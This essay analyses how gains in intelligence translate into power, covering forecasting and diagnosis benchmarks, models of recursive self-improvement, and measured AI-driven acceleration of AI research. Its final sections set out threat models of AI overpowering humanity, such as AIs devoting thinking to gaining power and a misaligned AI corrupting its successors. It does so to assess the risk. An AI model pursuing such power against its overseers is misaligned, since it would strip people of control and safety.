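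ForecastBench, a separate test, has produced similar results. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgement about unusual events.

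Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical adjustment ever since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound and the institute acknowledges the problem. The Metaculus tournaments avoid it because both teams answer the same questions at the same time. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says it is now close.

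Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore narrowly survived so far. *AI and Its Consequences* forecast the opposite, giving a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people by the end of November 2026. The Metaculus results don't clearly show that it has. We should expect AI to draw level with people both if it is about to overtake them and if people are already near the ceiling. The next few tournaments should be more informative. If much better models keep tying with the professionals, the ceiling explanation will become more plausible.

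The Brier score measures the squared error of a forecast, so always answering 50% scores 0.25 and perfect foresight scores 0. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that the professionals on Metaculus score 0.13 better than always answering 50%, while prediction markets in sport score only 0.04 better. The professionals could therefore improve by at most about 0.12, but nobody knows how much of their remaining error is due to chance.

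Sports forecasting looks closer to its ceiling. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven language models on 104 football matches and found no statistically significant differences between them. On a version of the Brier score for three possible results, the best model's forecasts two hours before each match scored 0.497 and bookmakers' odds scored 0.498. We would expect such similar scores near a ceiling, although the models and the bookmakers may also be missing the same information.

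More bots didn't help either. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. Copies of an AI will probably have to contribute different evidence or ideas to forecast better together than one does alone.

### Diagnosis

Machines seem to have much more room to improve on doctors' diagnoses. In 2025 Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO and a group of physicians on simulated versions of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Both could ask questions and order tests. MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly and the physicians about 20%, though the physicians weren't allowed to consult reference materials.

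The AI made less than a fifth as many errors as the physicians, but the physicians were generalists, and a specialist might do better on a case in their own field. The patients were also simulated, so the test left out delays such as waiting for a scan. The AI's score can rise by only about 15 more percentage points, so the gains on this test must eventually shrink.

A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 300 more of them right than physicians would. If the right diagnosis changes the treatment for a third of those 300, and the new treatment helps half of the patients who receive it, 50 people benefit. This could be a very good reason to use the AI, but only 5% of patients benefit from a 30-percentage-point improvement in accuracy.

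### Mathematics

In mathematics, machines have now solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a certain determinant calculated from a system of polynomial formulas is a nonzero constant, other polynomial formulas can undo the system. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also makes the conjecture false in every higher dimension. Smith reports in Noahpinion that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

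Around the same time, AI solved an important open problem in quantum cryptography. Smith adds that the best models now have little trouble with the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed.

These results show no sign that mathematicians were near a ceiling. They also fit Jones's expectation that AI will speed up research most where nearly all the work is thinking. The size of the gain is harder to judge, because we can't add up theorems as we can points in a chess match, and a theorem may have no practical use for decades.

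### From code to software

In programming, success at a task can easily fail to produce a comparable gain in results. For example, a company's programmers might use AI to write code 2.8 times as fast, while the company releases only 30% more software.

A bottleneck like those in Jones's model could produce these numbers. If writing code used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, review, testing and approval took the rest, the whole job now takes

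0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the time it took before, so the company can release about 1.3 times as much software. Even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.56 times.

The numbers could be the same if the programmers use AI to write code that wasn't worth writing before. Such code can work perfectly and still be of little use.

### Profits and productivity

The effects of AI are hard to see in the economy as a whole. Smith, writing in Noahpinion in 2026, found fairly strong but not amazing productivity growth and no significant disruption to employment.

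Company profits are an unreliable measure of how much AI has produced. If every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, which passes the benefit to customers. Profits could then stay flat even though the industry had become more productive.

Many people hardly use AI at work. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use it, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of employees use it daily. If AI made those employees 10% more productive and did nothing for anyone else, the workforce's output would rise by about 1.6%. Spread over three years, that gain would be easy to miss among the other things that affect productivity.

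### Bottlenecks, slow adoption or little value?

Smith quotes two explanations for why so little has changed. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. The investor Clifford Sosin thinks AI does well at coding, mathematics and administrative work because people can check the answers and the problems are fairly regular. He argues that most important questions concern complex systems, where a better reasoner still has to gather new facts from the world. Slow adoption may also explain the lack of change. According to the economic historian Paul David, American factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, partly because their owners had to redesign the buildings first.

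The extra intelligence may also be worth little in most jobs. An accountant who already gets nearly every tax return right can't gain much from a model that gets them all right.

We would have to change one thing at a time to tell these explanations apart. A software company could randomly assign the newest model to some teams and last year's to others, with the same reviewers and deadlines. If the teams with the newest model released no more software and attracted no more users, the reason could be either a bottleneck or the low value of extra intelligence in that work. The company could then give both groups more reviewers and faster testing. If the teams with the newest model pulled ahead, a bottleneck had been limiting the benefit of the better model. If they still didn't, the extra intelligence was probably worth little in that work, at least for now.

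If slow adoption instead explains the small gains so far, companies that have reorganized their work around AI should be well ahead of similar companies that haven't, and the others should catch up as they reorganize, even if the models stop improving. Comparing companies that chose to adopt AI with those that didn't isn't enough to test this, because the adopters may have had better managers to begin with.

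If AI has sped up a company's coding more than its releases, the cause could be a bottleneck in review or testing, or a shortage of useful things to build, but not slow adoption by its programmers. Across the economy, slow adoption must be part of the explanation, because three quarters of businesses don't use AI at all. The explanations can therefore all be true at once, in different industries or at different stages of the same job.

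### Success at a task and power

Even a very large advantage at a task doesn't by itself give power over what happens outside it. Leela's chess opponents agree to play, follow the rules and accept the result. In a dispute outside chess, they could refuse to take part or get help from others. An accurate forecaster needs money to bet with, or somebody who will act on the forecast. A diagnostic system needs a doctor to prescribe treatment, or permission to prescribe it itself.

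Success can lead people to give an AI more money and authority. A hospital that sees an AI diagnose patients better than its doctors has a reason to let it order tests, and a fund that profits from an AI's forecasts has a reason to give it more to invest. Test scores don't measure this, so we would need to record how much authority people give AI systems as the systems improve, and how often they take it back.

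The power may also go to someone other than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest can use the most persuasive AI, the companies that supply it may gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Their influence would come partly from the AI's ability and partly from their control over who can use it.

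## Which arguments about AI power depend on which kind of return

The argument that an AI will improve itself very quickly depends on a high marginal return on reinvestment, meaning that the AI can use each gain in intelligence to get another large gain. The argument that AI will overpower humanity depends on a large difference in total power between the AI systems and everyone who opposes them. Either condition could hold without the other.

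### Yudkowsky's k

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, but that would happen only if each gain in intelligence helped enough in producing the next.

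Yudkowsky explains the condition with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. In a nuclear bomb, k might be about 2.3.

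For an AI, k is the further gain in intelligence that it gets by reinvesting one unit of gain. If k stays the same, a first gain of one unit eventually leads to a total gain of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and has no limit otherwise. The total is 2 if k is 0.5, and 100 if k is 0.99. Self-improvement can therefore run out and still multiply the first gain by a hundred.

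In the "intelligence fizzle", one of three scenarios Yudkowsky describes, k is less than 1 because each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing power than the last. An AI that puts in work w gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000, it gets back 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario engineers could build artificial von Neumanns, but millions of them would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

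In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, roughly as it has been for the world economy. AIs do a small share of the world's thinking at first and take on more as they get cheaper. Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles every year or even every month.

In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short, because the AI can rewrite its own software or obtain more computers without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky points out that farming, science and computers all brought compound growth, even though nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects it to grow much faster than we did.

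The fizzle scenario needs low returns at two separate steps, from reinvestment to intelligence and from intelligence to power. Low returns at the first step would stop the artificial von Neumanns from improving themselves, but these systems would be useless only if extra thinking also achieved very little.

### Gains that shrink each time

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that an AI might improve itself infinitely often without getting far. If each improvement is half as big as the last, he writes, the AI will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. With a starting level of 1 and a first gain of 1/2, its intelligence approaches

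1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

When k is 0.5, each gain covers half of the remaining distance to 2, so the total never passes 2. This limit also depends on the size of the first gain, because the final level is the starting level plus twice that gain. If the first gain were ten times the starting level, the AI would end up 21 times as intelligent as it began.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that gains can shrink forever and still add up to more than any limit. His example is

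1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This sum has no limit because we can always add another half by taking enough terms. After 1/2, the next two terms, 1/3 and 1/4, add up to more than 1/2 because each is at least 1/4. The next four, from 1/5 to 1/8, also add up to more than 1/2 because each is at least 1/8. The same is true of the next eight, the next sixteen, and so on.

| Terms added up | Walsh's sum | Yampolskiy's sum |
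|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | Just under 2 | 5.19 |
| 1 million | Just under 2 | 14.39 |

The marginal return falls towards zero in both columns, but only Walsh's total has a limit. But Yampolskiy's total grows so slowly that an AI making one improvement a month would need about 1,030 years to reach ten times its starting level, so his example doesn't show that an AI with such returns would improve quickly. He adds that an AI might also get better at finding improvements, in which case its gains might not shrink at all.

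### Ord's equation

How fast an AI improves depends on how long each improvement takes as well as how big it is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for this:

Ȧ = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's capability and Ȧ is the rate at which it grows. The constant k sets the speed of growth and is different from Yudkowsky's k. The exponent r determines the shape of the growth. Doubling the AI's capability doubles its rate of improvement if r is 1, and less than doubles it if r is less than 1. The table shows what happens if A starts at 1, k is 1, and time is measured in years.

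| r | A after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 0 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 2,601 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,026 | About 10⁴³ |
| 2 | Infinite | – | – |

When r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but has no upper limit. With r at 0.5, for example, an extra unit of capability in the tenth year speeds up progress only a sixth as much as it did at the start, but by then the AI is 36 times as capable. Even with r at −1, where a more capable AI makes slower progress, its capability eventually passes any level. When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. An infinite result means that the model must stop being accurate before then.

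Ord also explains how an explosion could happen even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Several recent models adapt an equation by the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones whose model of bottlenecks appears above). In it, adding researchers brings diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work. An exponent λ (lambda) of at most 1 represents this effect. A second number, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A is how efficiently they use those computers, then each gain in efficiency also adds researchers, and

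r = 1 + λ − β

Suppose λ is 0.6, so that twice as many researchers get only about 1.5 times as much done, and β is 0.4, so that ideas get harder to find. Then r is 1.2, and growth in the model explodes despite diminishing returns of both kinds. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and growth doesn't explode. Ord calls such an explosion a "labour explosion", because the AIs become more numerous rather than more intelligent.

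### The time each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. Fermi's pile shows how much this time matters. Its output took two minutes to double because some neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

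Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only

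2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Here Walsh's halving sum applies to time, so the total time is limited while capability can grow without limit. If generation times shrink fast enough, even Yampolskiy's dwindling gains would pass every level of capability by a certain date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over the research, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. Grace points out that technology already helps to improve technology, so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't mean it is fast.

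### Felten's logarithmic case

The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), doubts that intelligence will grow even exponentially. Chess programs improved in a nearly straight line on the Elo scale for more than 30 years, while their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially. Felten suggests that designing better machines may be similar, with an AI's rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. An AI whose intelligence rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast. Its intelligence at time T would be roughly T·log(T), which grows barely faster than a straight line.

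This growth is slow, but unlike Yudkowsky's fizzle it never stops. Felten's logarithm gives the amount added in each period, while Yudkowsky's gives the total that the AI gets back.

The evidence from chess also depends on the scale. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A player who is twice as strong on that measure has two-to-one odds of winning, and chess programs have improved exponentially on it. Neither scale is obviously the right one for judging how good a machine is at designing machines. We need to know how much sooner a better designer would finish the next design, and chess ratings don't measure that.

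### How much AI has sped up AI research

In 2016, Walsh thought one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion was that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Neural networks had learned to recognize speech, but people had made all the improvements to the networks. People no longer make all of these improvements. In September 2026, ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported that leading AI companies thought autonomous self-improvement was near.

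Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also states that Anthropic doesn't yet have an AI that can develop its own successor without people, and that such an AI is not inevitable. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, for the same reason that it is a poor measure of useful software. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a public document in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the factor was already above 2.

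METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

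Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers. The company had reasons both to understate and to overstate the speed-up. Its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

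As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a doubling of the rate of progress may mean that AI has sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two are equally important, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about these figures, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

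On these estimates, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. Returns to research labour therefore diminish steeply, but AI still speeds up progress a great deal because it can supply so much more labour.

We can't tell from the estimates whether an explosion has begun. If AI made research twice as fast and the factor stayed at two, the company would do ten years' work in five, but an explosion requires the factor to keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and infers from a simple extrapolation that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. Ord's mathematics is a reason to distrust such extrapolations. Whether growth explodes depends on the whole curve, so we can't confirm or rule out an explosion from returns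 over a limited period unless we already know the curve's form. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is faster than exponential, but if that pattern continued, the total would never become infinite.

### Could AI overpower humanity?

Whether AI systems could defeat the rest of the world depends on their total power compared with that of everyone opposing them, including the numbers and resources on each side. An AI that improved itself explosively could therefore still be too weak to win, and AI systems could be strong enough even if they had stopped improving.

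The S-shaped curve from the beginning of this reference shows how large this gap can be where the curve is nearly flat. At an intelligence of 100, an AI on that curve has twice the power of a person, and doubling its intelligence would add less than a hundredth of a per cent to its power. One such AI would be no threat to eight billion people. But if power added up, four billion such AIs would match humanity and 40 billion would have ten times its power, even though the marginal return to intelligence is equally small in all three cases.

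Marginal returns can also be high while total returns are small. A single AI slightly more capable than the cleverest person might be at the point where extra intelligence adds the most power, and still have negligible power compared with a whole society.

Grace contrasts AIs that together barely exceed von Neumann with AIs that match a million civilizations. This contrast depends on the AIs' total amount of thinking rather than how clever each one is. She says the usual argument for AI risk leaves out this quantity, which is an empirical matter.

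AI systems may use most of their thinking for the work people give them, so the total amount of thinking doesn't show how much goes into gaining power. Grace asks how much of the thinking is aimed at any goal, how much of that serves the AIs' own goals, and how much of that goes into gaining power. Suppose AI systems do as much thinking as ten billion people, and the three shares are 10%, 1% and 10%. They then put as much thinking into gaining power as a million people would. That is 0.01% of the total, but ten times the workforce of the Manhattan Project.

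Resources can change the comparison in either direction. People control the weapons, factories and courts, and those who oppose a group of AIs can have AI tools of their own. Grace observes that much of the argument for AI risk would apply equally to corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual. Yet people mostly keep corporations under control. One possible reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate. Anyone who makes this reply has to explain why AI systems wouldn't depend on people in the same way.

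Self-improvement matters to this argument because it affects how large the gap becomes before anyone can respond. If research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would put a developer as far ahead as a 30-month lead does at the old speed. Ord lists this among the dangers, along with the chance that a single misaligned AI could corrupt all its successors. Both dangers could arise even if growth were no faster than exponential.

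### "Returns diminish, so AI will gain little"

Felten observes that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. Each doubling can help to find drugs or evaluate treatments, but health has improved slowly. He uses this to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, and it is relevant evidence on that question. Walsh goes further and suggests that without runaway growth, AI may affect society less dramatically than people have predicted.

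To conclude that AI will gain little, we would also need to know that the remaining gains are small in total. A ten-billion-fold increase is about 33 doublings. If each doubling had added a month to the average lifespan, the total would be less than three years, and another 33 doublings would add the same again. Whether that is small depends on how many doublings remain and what we compare the result with.

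To make the argument valid, someone could claim that each further improvement adds at most a certain amount, that developers can make only a limited number of them, and that multiplying these two limits gives a total that is small by a stated standard. They would also have to assume that AI won't raise the value of later improvements, for example by removing a bottleneck.

### "Humans tower over chimpanzees, so AI will tower over humans"

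Grace describes a common form of this argument, which holds that humans and other apes have only slightly different brains but hugely different abilities, so any progress past the human level will make AI unimaginably superhuman. The unstated premise is that abilities rise as steeply with intelligence above the human level as below it.

Part of the human lead may come from better communication, and an AI trained on human writing already benefits from that communication. Grace adds that even if our ancestors did make one especially powerful cognitive advance, AI researchers won't necessarily make the same advance just above the human level.

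The argument becomes valid if we add two premises, that whatever produced the human lead has yet to have most of its effect and that AI will go as far beyond us as we went beyond chimpanzees. The first premise could be supported by identifying an ability that clearly limits human achievement, such as holding many ideas in mind at once, and showing that AIs that are better at it achieve much more in the world.

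Without those premises, the human lead shows only that a more intelligent species can be far more powerful than a less intelligent one.

### "Clever people are not powerful, so intelligence is weak"

Grace concludes only that intelligence "may not be an overwhelming advantage", based on the modest incomes and influence of clever people. A few clear cases of clever people without power are enough to support this conclusion.

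Comparing people's intelligence with their success isn't enough to show that intelligence is weak. The differences between people are probably not a fair sample of all possible differences in intelligence, because no person is as far above the average human as the average human is above a chimpanzee. A person's own success also isn't a fair measure of what their intelligence achieves if they are an inventor, because inventors' ideas mostly benefit other people.

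An argument of this kind can hold for an AI that is no smarter than the cleverest people, runs as a single copy, and needs other people's money and permission as much as they do. Such an AI will probably gain no more power than those people have. The conclusion no longer follows if there are a million copies, or if the AI's owners give it control of their money.

### "Intelligence has a limit, so it is safe"

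Walsh lists several limits that any thinking machine would face. It couldn't send signals faster than light, predict when a radioactive atom will decay, or solve problems that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He admits that we have no reason to think humans are close to the limits of intelligence, but adds that we have little reason to think the limits are far above us. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to matter in practice.

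A limit on the returns to intelligence doesn't by itself show that AI is safe. Perfect play is the limit in chess, but engines that fall short of it still beat every human. An argument for safety also needs the premise that the limit is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

Ord suggests that progress could stop long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, either at the best that today's kind of chip or neural network can do or at what an AI can learn from the available data. But he warns that self-improvement could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change. If AI made research ten times as fast, society would have one year to adapt to a decade's worth of progress.

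An argument from limits needs the premises that no AI can exceed a certain level of intelligence, and that all the AIs that could exist at that level, with the resources they could obtain, would together still be weaker than the people opposing them. Those premises would rule out an AI takeover, but a person could still use an AI below that level to design a biological weapon.
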